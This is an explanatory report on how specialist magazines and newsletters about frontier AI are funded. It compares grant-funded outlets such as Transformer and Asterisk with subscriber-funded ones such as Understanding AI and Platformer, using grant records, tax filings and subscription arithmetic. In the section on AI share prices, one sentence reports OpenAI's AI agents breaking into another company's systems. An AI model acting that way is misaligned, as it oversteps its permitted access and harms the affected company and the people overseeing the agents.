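# Donor-funded magazines and newsletters on frontier AI, compared with reader-funded ones

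## The publications and who pays for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Newspapers and technology sites cover it, as do a small number of specialist email newsletters and a few magazines. Some of these specialist publications get most of their money from grants by donors who also fund work on AI safety. Others rely on paying readers, and in many cases the writer earns a salary elsewhere.

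Most of these outlets have very few staff. Platformer, which covers AI and social platforms, has three people on its masthead, and Transformer, which covers the politics of advanced AI, has six. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes about five posts a week in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and warns readers that he "cannot do full fact checking on everything". These publications usually arrive by email, and much of what they publish goes to people with a professional interest in the subject. Transformer began as a private weekly summary for hundreds of AI professionals, some of them in government. When its editor, Shakeel Hashim, opened it to everyone, he aimed it at policymakers. In the launch post, he called it "unashamedly opinionated" and told readers he thought AI needed regulation, which a reporter on a daily paper would not normally do.

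General newsrooms do far more AI reporting in total. In *38.4*, a podcast episode on AI journalism from around the time of the 2024 US election, Hashim told the host, Daniel Filan, that most of it comes from technology publications such as The Verge and the technology desks of the big newspapers. Filan had asked why AI had no trade press like the one pig farmers have. Hashim thought that technology had become too important for one, and that the general press had absorbed it much as it absorbs politics. He thought a quick digest of everything was missing, since newsletters from media companies mostly promote their own articles. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit that publishes Transformer, also complains in its fundraising that even a technology desk that follows AI closely will put product releases and funding deals ahead of slower trends.

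The field grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Timothy B. Lee, a reporter with a master's degree in computer science, started the newsletter Understanding AI in March 2023. He wrote in *About Timothy B. Lee* that ChatGPT surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had. He also had reason to want an income that didn't depend on an employer. He had worked for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, and he reminded readers who disliked paywalls that all three had laid people off in recent years.

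Newsletter platforms made it easier for journalists to leave their employers. Substack is the largest of these platforms in this field. Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter* describes its terms, under which the writer builds an audience and charges it, and Substack keeps 10% of the revenue. Casey Newton took this route before ChatGPT was released. When he left The Verge in 2020, about 24,000 people read each free edition of his newsletter. Two years later, he reported just under 75,000 readers of Platformer, thousands of them paying.

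Donors came in at about the same time. Tarbell started in 2022, and its staff have put the number of full-time AI reporters at "just a few dozen". That estimate deserves some caution, because the shortage of reporters is Tarbell's case for existing. Hashim explained the shortage to Filan by saying that newsrooms have too little money and AI moves too fast for them to build desks in time. This fits what Lee, whose work is funded by readers, describes.

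### Four ways of paying

A donor-funded publication gets most of its money from grants or large gifts and usually charges readers nothing. Transformer is a clear example. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, supplies most of its money, and Hashim said everything in it is free because of Tarbell's support. AI Frontiers, a magazine of essays by outside experts, is harder to classify because its donor and editor are hardly separate. Its money comes from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and campaigns for safety standards. According to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks* page, Hendrycks is both the magazine's editor-in-chief and the nonprofit's director.

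Reader-funded publications get most of their money from subscriptions. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton describes the publication as "supported by its readers", though its free weekly edition may carry an advertisement. Mowshowitz has no paywall and asks only for voluntary payments. He also does paid consulting.

Some publications combine subscriptions with grants, fellowships, advertising or patrons, and this mixed funding is more common in the field than the labels "donor-funded" and "reader-funded" suggest. Asterisk, a quarterly print magazine from the San Francisco Bay Area, lists donors, subscriptions and a Coefficient Giving grant as sources of income but does not say how much comes from each. It also asks for major gifts, so subscriptions probably do not cover its costs. AI is one of several subjects it covers, and the editors mention cults and African housing policy alongside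 it.

Understanding AI was reader-funded before it joined this group. Lee began with "no outside investors or donors" and wanted readers to supply all of his income. In late 2024, he told subscribers in *1,000 true fans* (Lee, 2024) that the newsletter was financially viable. He then took on a second reporter, Kai Williams, who is supported by a Tarbell fellowship. In *Welcome Kai!*, Lee told readers that some of Tarbell's funders believe AI poses an existential risk, and said that he did not plan to change his coverage. Williams still described himself as supported through Tarbell in 2026, so although readers may well supply all of Lee's income, they do not fund the whole newsletter.

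The last type is employer-funded, meaning that an AI company, a think tank or an advocacy group pays the writer's salary. These employers' interests vary widely. Clark, who writes the research digest Import AI, co-founded Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Risto Uuk runs the EU AI Act Newsletter and is also head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. The institute is a nonprofit that works against extreme risks from technology, and it lobbies on the law the newsletter covers. The Center for AI Safety also publishes its own newsletter. Friedland has written *policy.ai*, a monthly digest on AI and security, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank.

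AI as Normal Technology is a borderline case in this group. Its writers are Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. A university post, like a think-tank job, frees a writer from needing subscribers, but Princeton does not sell AI models or campaign about them.

| Publication | Publisher or author | Main income | Price to readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
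| Transformer | Tarbell Center | Donor-funded, mainly by Coefficient Giving | Free | News and analysis of advanced AI for decision-makers |
| AI Frontiers | Center for AI Safety | Donor-funded, by its publisher | Free | Expert essays and debate |
| Asterisk | Obelus, a nonprofit | Mixed: donors, subscriptions, a Coefficient Giving grant | Print issues on sale | Long essays, on AI among other things |
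| Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee | Mixed: subscriptions, plus a Tarbell-supported reporter | Some posts free; $8 a month when charging began in 2023 | Explaining how AI works and what it changes |
| Platformer | Casey Newton | Reader-funded, with some advertising | At least one free edition a week, the rest for subscribers | Reporting on AI, platforms and the people behind them |
| Don’t Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Reader-funded by voluntary payment, plus consulting | Free | Weekly survey of AI news, including catastrophic risk |
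| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | Employer-funded | Free | Safety news for readers without technical training |
| EU AI Act Newsletter | Future of Life Institute | Employer-funded | Free | Following the EU's AI law |
| policy.ai | CSET, Georgetown University | Employer-funded | Free | AI and security policy |
| AI as Normal Technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Employer-funded, loosely: Princeton posts | Free | Commentary that treats AI as an ordinary technology |
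| Import AI | Clark | Employer-funded: Anthropic | Free | Weekly digest of AI research |

Policy.ai may have stopped publication, since the newest issue on its page in July 2026 covered events of autumn 2025. The two advocacy newsletters were still appearing in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) came out before the law's August deadline, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026.

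By the publishers' own figures, the outlets that charge readers have the largest audiences. Understanding AI had over 390,000 subscribers in May 2026, most of whom read only the free posts, and Newton claims more than 200,000 weekly readers. Clark gives a figure of 70,000 for Import AI, Uuk's profile lists over 45,000 for the EU newsletter, and the AI Safety Newsletter had over 23,000. Transformer had just over 6,000 in September 2025, when Tarbell hoped to increase that to over 40,000. Because the counts mix subscribers with readers and come from different dates, only large differences between them are meaningful.

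### The donors

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and argument, was an early source of money for AI safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical account of the movement's media grants, its followers broadly believe that AI could badly harm or even destroy humanity unless people manage its development carefully.

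Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds a good deal of AI safety research and advocacy, and is Tarbell's largest donor. It also funds other causes, and gave money to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for journalism on economic growth.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a smaller presence in this field. The Washington Examiner describes it as a funder that effective altruists have come to rely on, and one of its co-founders, Andrew Critch, writes about AI risk on the movement's main forum. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry lists the fund as a supporter of Tarbell in 2024 and 2025, and the fund also offered to match other people's donations.

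The Tarbell Center passes money from these donors to journalists. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022, after time in a nonprofit incubator, and named it after Ida Tarbell, who investigated Standard Oil. Besides publishing Transformer, it gives grants to reporters and pays for fellows to spend nine months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and Time, so the donors' money also reaches the general press.

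It also reaches the reader-funded press, and not only through Williams. Newton and Lee both sit on the panel that judges applications for Tarbell's grants, according to Creative Writing News. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes one of the newsletters in the table, has donated to Tarbell. Comparing donor-funded outlets with reader-funded ones therefore means comparing people who often know and help each other.

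### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Tarbell's staff have written that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might bring engineered pandemics, systems that escape control or mass unemployment. Transformer's editors are more guarded. They see a "non-negligible chance" that such technology is close and some chance that it would endanger society, but they do not claim to know how likely either is.

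According to a short notice of their essay (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They expect AI to matter, as electricity did. They argue that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this does not require drastic policy. The argument then depends on how autonomous the systems will become, how soon, and whether ordinary regulation and engineering can keep up. After the essay drew far more attention than they expected, they changed their newsletter's name from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology.

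Hashim told Filan that many reporters think talk of human-level AI is marketing. He thought the suspicion was reasonable, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but he believed the researchers meant what they said.

Public interest in AI risk has fluctuated. After 2022 more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but interest then faded. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the subject as a conversation that most people had dropped. By that autumn, Platformer had run headlines about a "fringe obsession" that everyone was suddenly discussing and about an AI industry begging for a slowdown. These shifts make it harder to judge whether funding affects coverage, because a newsletter that gives the risk a lot of space at the end of 2026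 may just be following the news, whereas one that did so in 2024 stood out.

The funding matters because few readers can settle the dispute themselves. They depend on writers to choose which warnings to report and which experts to believe, and some of the people paying those writers already hold a view. Moskovitz, for example, signed a 2023 declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hostile outlets conclude that the money shapes the coverage. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes a billionaire-backed "fear factory", and the Washington Examiner accuses the donors of paying to insert sympathetic reporters into newsrooms. Crosson answers that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy.

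Both could be partly right because of a selection effect: donors may pick writers who already agree with them, and then have no need to interfere. Hashim was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he started Transformer, so his concern about AI probably didn't come from a grant. The other types of publication have similar problems. A writer who depends on subscribers may drift towards what they like to hear, and Clark has his company's interests to consider.

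Funding could affect these publications' sourcing, since a donor who pays for a newsletter may also pay the researchers its writers quote. It could also affect their tone, such as how near or likely the writers make catastrophe sound. Free newsletters can reach policymakers more easily because officials don't have to ask anyone for a subscription, and reaching them is a large part of what Transformer's backers are paying for. The publications' credibility depends on how readers judge the funding once they learn of it, and readers may be too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

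## How grants reach a publication and what they pay for

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $730,000 to "incubate and launch" the magazine Asterisk. It classed the grant as part of its work to grow the community of people who focus on reducing global catastrophic risks, and gave the same reason for a second grant, of $937,231, in April 2023. *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) lists a third grant, of $1,134,769 in May 2024, under the programme's new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed about a dozen focus areas, including farm animal welfare and forecasting but not journalism.

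In Coefficient Giving's current call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the grantmaking term "capacity building" means bringing more people into careers devoted to these risks, supporting those already doing the work, and sharing knowledge about it. "Transformative" AI is AI that would change civilisation at least as much as farming or industry did. Magazines and newsletters are eligible, but presumably compete for funding with the other eligible projects, which include bootcamps, reading groups, conferences and career advice.

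It is less clear how much this purpose affects what a magazine prints. Coefficient asks for "thoughtful evidence-based discussion". Its hypothetical examples of projects to fund include a documentary with arguments for and against the idea that AI systems might scheme, and a book about AI's effects on society that covers more than the bad scenarios. Asterisk's publisher, Obelus, also states its own purpose more broadly, telling the US tax authorities that the magazine educates the public about AI, other new technologies, science, global health and human flourishing.

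The grant's purpose probably matters most at renewal, when the funder has to judge whether the magazine was worth the money. A newspaper owner might look at sales or scoops, but a capacity-building team has reason to ask how many readers went on to work on AI risk. Editors who know this may therefore write for likely recruits. This is an inference from the programme's aims, as Coefficient's guidance sets no such test for magazines.

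### From application to renewal

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most grantees themselves rather than through applications. A grant investigator, the member of staff who handles the case, talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, the investigator typically spends one to three months on it and takes up about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator asks what the work would achieve, what might go wrong and what the grantee would do with a smaller or larger sum. Senior managers then read a longer write-up and often decide within two weeks. Their discussions occasionally change the proposal, for example by narrowing its focus or adding money for an extra hire.

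Coefficient usually recommends a grant to a body that holds the money, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and makes the payment. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's managers approved have gone through, so in practice one investigator and a few senior people make the decision.

Magazines and newsletters can also apply through Coefficient's open call for AI capacity-building projects. Coefficient expects to decide most applications within three months. Sometimes the idea for a project comes from the funder. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, describes "active grantmaking", in which staff write a proposal for an organisation they would like to exist and pitch it to possible founders. The word "incubate" in the first Asterisk grant may indicate similarly close involvement, but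 Open Philanthropy did not state in its note on the grant whose idea the magazine was.

By default, Coefficient Giving does not ask grantees for formal written reports. The grant investigator usually gets in touch every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress and problems. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees to report significant changes in their budget or activities to their programme officer. Those with restricted grants, which fund a specified project, must return unspent money at the end or ask for an extension. Coefficient publishes basic information about its grants on its website by default, but lets grantees decide whether to name it in published research.

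Renewal means another investigation, with more attention to what the grantee has done since the last one. The fullest public account is *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, from a different part of Coefficient Giving. The farm animal welfare team aims to start at least three months before a grant ends, and asks for a list of accomplishments, new goals and a two-year budget. If it decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same level, but it doesn't promise to. The AI capacity-building call doesn't mention such exit grants, and a small magazine would be unwise to count on one.

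### Asterisk's accounts

Asterisk was not a legal entity at first. Its launch post said that the Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money and manages salaries for a project that has not set up as one (Asterisk, 2022). The editors said they kept full editorial oversight. Because of the sponsorship, the first two grants went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the centre's legal parent. The third went to Obelus Inc., a nonprofit that started operating in 2024 and had one voting board member that year. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, also lists the third grant.

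The three grants total exactly $2,802,000. The second and third are not round amounts individually, but together they make a round $2,072,000. Open Philanthropy changed the third in September 2024. Perhaps it moved what was left of the 2023 grant from the old sponsor to Obelus.

Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, has the Obelus accounts for 2024.

| Obelus Inc., 2024 | Amount | Share of income or spending |
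|---|---|---|
| **Income** | **$1,267,723** | |
| Contributions and grants | $1,241,829 | 98% |
| Interest and other investment income | $13,393 | 1% |
| Sales of print copies | $12,501 | 1% |
| **Spending** | **$542,823** | |
| Staff | $251,993 | 46% |
| Writers and illustrators | $110,897 | 20% |
| Advertising | $82,853 | 15% |
| Distribution and website | $35,883 | 7% |
| Everything else | $61,197 | 11% |

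Asterisk had several sources of income in 2024, but almost all of its money came from donors. Obelus earned slightly more in bank interest than from selling magazines, and print sales covered about 2.3% of its costs. The public version of the filing omits contributors' names, but if Open Philanthropy paid all of its May 2024 grant that year, it supplied 91% of the contributions, and other donors gave about $107,000.

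The advertising figure is what Obelus spent on promotion, and it reported no income from selling advertisements. It spent between six and seven dollars on advertising for every dollar it took from print sales. A magazine that depended on those sales could not do that for long, but the spending makes more sense for one whose funder wants it to be read. Pay was modest, at $86,177 for the editor-in-chief and $77,953 for the managing editor.

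These accounts cover 2024, the company's first year, so there is no earlier year to compare them with, and the former sponsor may have paid some of the year's bills. A grant that arrives in one year may have to last for two or more, so the surplus of $724,900 isn't a profit in the usual sense. The accounts show no donor restrictions on the remaining money, so Obelus was apparently free to spend it on whatever the magazine needed. The 2025 filing would give a better idea of a normal year, but as of June 2026 Siviq had no filing for any year after 2024.

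Obelus ended 2024 with $736,542 in cash, enough for about 16 months at that year's rate of spending. Costs have probably risen since. In Asterisk's *Careers*, the magazine offered a new managing editor $90,000 to $120,000 and said it was about to take on four or five monthly columnists. It now has a publisher too. The editors must have found more money, because the cash should have run out by the spring of 2026 and, according to Asterisk's *About*, they were commissioning for a Winter 2027 issue.

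The source of the money is only partly public. The editors still list a Coefficient grant among their sources of income, although the May 2024 award appears to be the latest one with a published amount. Manifund's page *Asterisk Magazine* also lists $70,000 for a fellowship for AI bloggers. Manifund is a site where donors fund charitable projects, and it gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to give away. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, $60,000 of the fellowship money came through regrantors in June 2025. Print subscriptions may be bringing in more than in 2024, but they would have had to grow enormously to replace a grant.

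### Transformer's share of Tarbell's money

Transformer gets its money indirectly, through the Tarbell Center. Coefficient's staff decide how much to give Tarbell, and Tarbell's managers run Transformer alongside their other programmes. Tarbell supported Hashim as a journalist in residence in 2024, and the residency became a permanent job running the newsletter.

The Tarbell Center received $25,993,457 from 17 grants between 2022 and 2026, according to Trace, a public database of AI safety grants on Manifund's website. Coefficient gave $23,100,930 of this, or 89%, in five grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2,110,000, or 8%, including $807,000 in September 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave $593,334 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

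Trace lists 11 funders, which makes Tarbell's income look more varied than it is. Six are individuals who gave a total of $28,650 through Manifund. The Tarbell Center returned exactly that amount in September 2026, after Manifund decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had run the trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud, but Trace still includes the money. Trace also omits several donors named in Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for the Tarbell Center, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The entry gives no amounts, but these donors would have to have given nearly $3 million in total to bring Coefficient's share down to 80%.

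Tarbell could afford to return the Manifund donations on principle because they made up about 0.1% of its recorded income. If it returned Coefficient's money on similar grounds, it would probably have to end most of its work.

The $26 million is not Transformer's budget, which Tarbell's public fundraising page doesn't give. Most of Tarbell's programmes serve other newsrooms. In September 2025, Tarbell was trying to raise another $6.4 million for 2026 to fund 20 fellows on stipends of up to $70,000, $800,000 in grants to reporters, $500,000 in grants to newsrooms, a larger residency programme and a Transformer team of five. If Transformer's six staff earn what Asterisk offered its managing editor, their salaries would cost between $540,000 and $720,000 a year. This guess leaves out freelance writers, travel and software, but the newsletter is probably a fairly small part of Tarbell's spending.

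Tarbell's stated purpose is closer to journalism than Coefficient's. It wants reporters to hold AI companies to their voluntary safety commitments, expose corporate lobbying and recognise early signs of danger. It also wants to change what reporters believe. It blames poor coverage partly on journalists' scepticism about whether transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or endanger society, and says they are sceptical largely because they haven't studied the evidence. Reporters who have studied it and remain sceptical might object to that explanation. Tarbell wants AI reporting to have at least the urgency of reporting on climate change, and its donors are funding that aim as well as articles.

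### Newsletters inside safety organisations

Some newsletters, such as those of the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, have no grants or accounts of their own. A donor who gives either organisation general support pays for its research, campaigns, office rent and newsletter together.

Public records of such grants contain little detail. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11,510,081 over two years for a think tank in the same field. The description lists AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance, but doesn't give the amount for each. An outsider couldn't tell from a record like this whether the grant also paid for a newsletter, let alone what the newsletter cost.

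A newsletter funded through a parent organisation has some security. Its writer doesn't have to persuade a funder to support it for another two years, and a bad year for subscriptions doesn't affect its funding. But the organisation's managers can close it or change its subject whenever their priorities change. The funder judges the organisation's work as a whole and may never consider whether the newsletter is any good.

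### Depending on one decision

A grant lets an editor do without a paywall, and Asterisk and Transformer both publish their articles online for free. Neither has to please advertisers. An editor with two years of funding can also spend months on an article that will attract few readers, which is harder for a writer whose income depends on monthly renewals.

A publication funded mainly by one donor depends on that donor's decision to renew. A newsletter loses a few dollars when a reader cancels, but Asterisk might have lost around nine-tenths of its income at once if Coefficient had declined to renew its grant in 2024. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger. All three Asterisk grants together come to about 0.14% of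 that, so Coefficient could drop the magazine or keep funding it for years without giving the money much thought.

US tax law gives a publication that depends on one funder little reason to find others. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity normally has to show that enough of its support comes from the public. Coefficient pays many of its grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity from which a donor recommends gifts. It tells grantees that this money counts as public support, but that money directly from Good Ventures does not. A magazine can therefore get most of its income on one organisation's recommendation and still pass the test.

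A newsletter about AI policy that is funded by Open Philanthropy can hardly avoid covering it, because it is one of the largest donors to AI policy groups. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that critical articles, particularly a series in Politico, had bothered Open Philanthropy, and that it hired more political communications staff around the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Even if the funder makes no threat, an editor working on an article about Coefficient may remember that the grant is up for renewal in eight months. Grant agreements don't show whether editors hold back for this reason.

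### AI share prices and grant money

The money behind these publications has some connection to the companies they write about. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models. Moskovitz and Tallinn, Tarbell's second-largest donor, were both early investors in Anthropic.

The connection could become much stronger. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets if they went as planned. If the donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would add roughly $40 billion to American giving. Smith expected Coefficient, which he called a favourite of Anthropic executives, to be one of the two main channels for the money. Berger told him that Coefficient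 was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody knew how much these donors would give it.

Other donors already matter more to Coefficient than they did. Coefficient gave over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In a conversation on the website of Stanford PACS (2026), the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that more than $200 million of the year's giving came from people other than her and her husband, which is about a fifth of the total.

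The $40 billion estimate is uncertain. At an Asterisk event in July 2026, published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger pointed out that it depends on the valuations of two companies that could prove volatile. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has criticised large-scale philanthropy, doubted that newly rich people would give so quickly. Even in earlier periods of great wealth, he said, the rich gave only about 1 or 1.5% a year, and much of the new money could sit for years in donor-advised funds. But he also thought the estimate might be too low, because donors who expect AI to end scarcity within a decade or two have a reason to spend now.

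Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, called independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies being scrutinised. Stan's main example was Redwood Research, a safety organisation that has a $36 million grant from Coefficient and that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. The description fits the publications less well now, because most of their money comes from an older fortune, but it would fit better if Anthropic's staff became Coefficient's main donors.

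In that case, a fall in AI shares would probably affect a magazine only when its current grant ran out. The timing could be bad, since a crash might follow the kind of failure that most needs reporting. The donors' interests would also be more complicated than the hostile coverage of Tarbell suggests. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic could lose money if frightening stories about AI led to expensive regulation, which would give the donor a financial reason to prefer milder coverage. A crash could also hurt publications that live on subscriptions, as readers may lose interest in AI at the same time.

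### Would anyone else pay?

The usual argument for these grants is that they pay for work the market doesn't. Tarbell's staff point to investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, which take time that most newsrooms don't have. If an investigation leads a company to keep a safety promise, everyone benefits, including people who never subscribed. Economists call this a public good, and Berger told Asterisk's audience that governments and markets underfund many such goods. Reich is more suspicious of donors' power, but at the same event he suggested that the newly rich should pay to restore American journalism.

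There is a little evidence that grants improve reporting. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who donated to Tarbell, wrote in a review on Trace that Tarbell's journalists had usually read the paper they were asking about. He found that they made fewer factual errors than other reporters and often asked critical questions. His review draws on dealings with several of them, but he is a donor and works in the field they cover. An independent comparison of error rates would be more convincing.

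Mowshowitz, who depends on voluntary payments from readers, reviewed Tarbell in November 2025 and liked it enough to be happy for it to have more money. But he doubted whether the area needed more investment, because technology reporting was growing every day and he never had trouble finding material. His own newsletter supports his point, as do Understanding AI and Platformer, which built large audiences by charging some of their readers.

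The argument for grants seems strong for long investigations and for a magazine like Asterisk, whose print sales fell far short of its costs. It is weaker for weekly news and commentary, which reader-funded writers already produce in quantity. Transformer is in between. In other fields, employers in government and industry often pay a good deal for specialist news, so a paid version of Transformer might well survive, though probably with fewer officials among its readers.

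The counterargument is that one dominant funder narrows the field, even if it never interferes with an article. An editor who wants to start a donor-funded publication about AI risk has few funders to approach besides Coefficient, and will probably plan something its staff are likely to approve. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by the organisers of a new funding database, expects established funders to absorb much of the coming money. It describes these funders as best suited to large grants, to groups they have funded before and to people already in their networks. The organisers have an interest in describing the gap this leaves, because they are trying to fill it, but Asterisk's three successive grants and Tarbell's five fit their description.

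Other donors can make the problem worse by not giving. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the small donors whose money Tarbell returned, praised its work but disliked its efforts to raise money from anyone other than Open Philanthropy. He thought such fundraising, and matching campaigns in particular, hurt the wider effective altruism community by making its members compete for the same donations. This is poor advice for a news organisation, because a second and third large donor would make it easier to survive losing the first, though it may be reasonable for donors who share a goal and want to save effort.

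More donors won't help much if they all give through Coefficient, since the same staff would still choose the publications. Reich recommended that new donors do this because he thought intermediaries such as Coefficient would let them give quickly and well without hiring large staffs. Berger expected well under half of the new money to follow the lead of existing organisations like his. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls roughly half of the new money, will make its own choices. It could become a second large funder of writing about AI, although a newsletter that took its money would have difficulty covering OpenAI.

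Outsiders can't easily measure how far the field has narrowed, because Coefficient publishes its grants but not its refusals. They can see that Asterisk and Transformer have the same main funder, but they can't tell what other publications might have existed. A list of the magazines and newsletters Coefficient turned down, with the reasons, would be better evidence than anything now available.

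## How reader-funded newsletters earn their money, and where grants mix in

A writer who wants to live on subscriptions doesn't need a grantmaker's approval. Anyone can open an account on a newsletter platform, set a price and learn within a few months whether people will pay it. What the newsletter earns follows from a simple formula:

**yearly income = subscribers × paid conversion rate × price × (1 − fees)**

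"Subscribers" here means everyone on the mailing list, most of whom pay nothing, and the paid conversion rate is the share who pay. The fees are the 10% that Substack keeps plus card processing, which usually costs about another 3% plus some 30 cents a payment. The 30 cents adds little to the percentage on a $100 annual subscription, but on an $8 monthly one it brings the total to nearly 17%.

Suppose a newsletter has 11,000 subscribers and 5% of them pay $100 a year. Those 550 people pay $55,000, and after fees of about 13% the writer keeps about $48,000, less than one mid-career salary. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists pay of $75,000 to $120,000 a year for reporters, depending on experience and city, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. At the same subscription price and share of paying readers, the newsletter writer keeps an average of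 $4.35 a year per subscriber, including those who don't pay, and needs about 23,000 subscribers to earn $100,000.

| Yearly income after fees | Paying readers at $100 | List needed if 5% pay | If 2% pay | If 1% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 (the example) | 550 | 11,000 | 27,500 | 55,000 |
| $100,000 (one reporter) | 1,150 | 23,000 | 57,500 | 115,000 |
| $400,000 (four reporters) | 4,600 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 460,000 |
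| $500,000 (four, plus a quarter for other costs) | 5,750 | 115,000 | 287,000 | 575,000 |

A staff of four therefore needs a list of roughly 90,000 to 115,000 if 5% of subscribers pay. Transformer had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025. If 5% of them paid $100 a year, it would bring in about $26,000, against salaries of perhaps $540,000 to $720,000. To cover those salaries from 300 paying readers, Tarbell would have to charge each of them between $2,100 and $2,800 a year. Employers do pay prices like that for trade news, but few officials could afford it themselves. With the 40,000 subscribers Tarbell was hoping for, the price would fall to between $310 and $415.

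The conversion rate, the share of readers who pay, is the least certain number here. Five per cent is a common rule of thumb, but newsletters in this field rarely publish the real figure. In 2022 Newton reported just under 75,000 readers and thousands of paying ones, which puts his rate somewhere between 3% and 13%. A reader commenting on *7 charts that show why you should advertise on Understanding AI* (Lee, 2026) guessed that about 1% of Lee's audience paid $79 a year, which would bring in around $215,000 a year before fees. The rate could plausibly fall as a list grows, because the keenest readers tend to subscribe first.

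The formula also leaves out cancellations. If three in ten paying readers cancel each year (an invented but plausible figure), the writer in the example has to find 165 new ones to stay at $48,000. The terms also affect each other. A higher price puts some people off paying, and a stricter paywall may persuade more readers to pay while making it harder for new ones to find the newsletter.

### Four newsletters and their income

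Understanding AI has changed its funding more than the others have. At first, Lee sometimes added to his subscription income by freelancing for sites such as Slate and Ars Technica or letting them republish his work. Tarbell then began supporting Williams. According to headlines in the newsletter's archive, Lee told subscribers on 1 June 2026 that their money now directly supported Williams, and four weeks later he was looking for advertisers. Paying readers don't see the advertisements.

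Lee had a large readership to offer advertisers, which he put at around 190,000 in March 2026 and more than 290,000 in August. The 390,000 subscribers listed on the newsletter's home page don't fit these figures if the count dates from May, so it probably comes from later in the year or includes people he doesn't count as readers. In his March survey, nearly half of the respondents said they had found the newsletter through a recommendation from Substack itself. Several other Substack writers, including Nate Silver, Matt Yglesias, and Narayanan and Kapoor, had each sent him thousands of sign-ups. Signing up on a recommendation takes little effort, so many of these readers may never pay, but advertisers can still reach them.

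Over 1,000 people answered the survey. A quarter did technical work, 27% were helping to develop or deploy AI systems, and 19% controlled technology budgets at their companies. Lee published the results to attract advertisers, and only about one reader in 190 replied, so the typical reader probably has less money to spend and less interest in AI than these figures suggest.

AI companies are the natural advertisers for such an audience, but *Our advertising principles* (Lee, 2026) rules out sponsorship by companies Lee is likely to write about, such as Anthropic, Waymo and Nvidia. Lee also won't let a sponsor advertise on stories about its own industry, so a company that builds data centres can't sponsor an article about them. These rules must cost him money. He does allow sponsors to support coverage of broad topics, including robotics.

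Some of his articles are for subscribers only. Anyone can read the start of *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Williams, 2026), a yearly round-up of figures on investment and AI's effects, but only subscribers can finish it. It is the sort of reference article that a professional might pay for or charge to an employer, and it contains no scoop that the public urgently needs.

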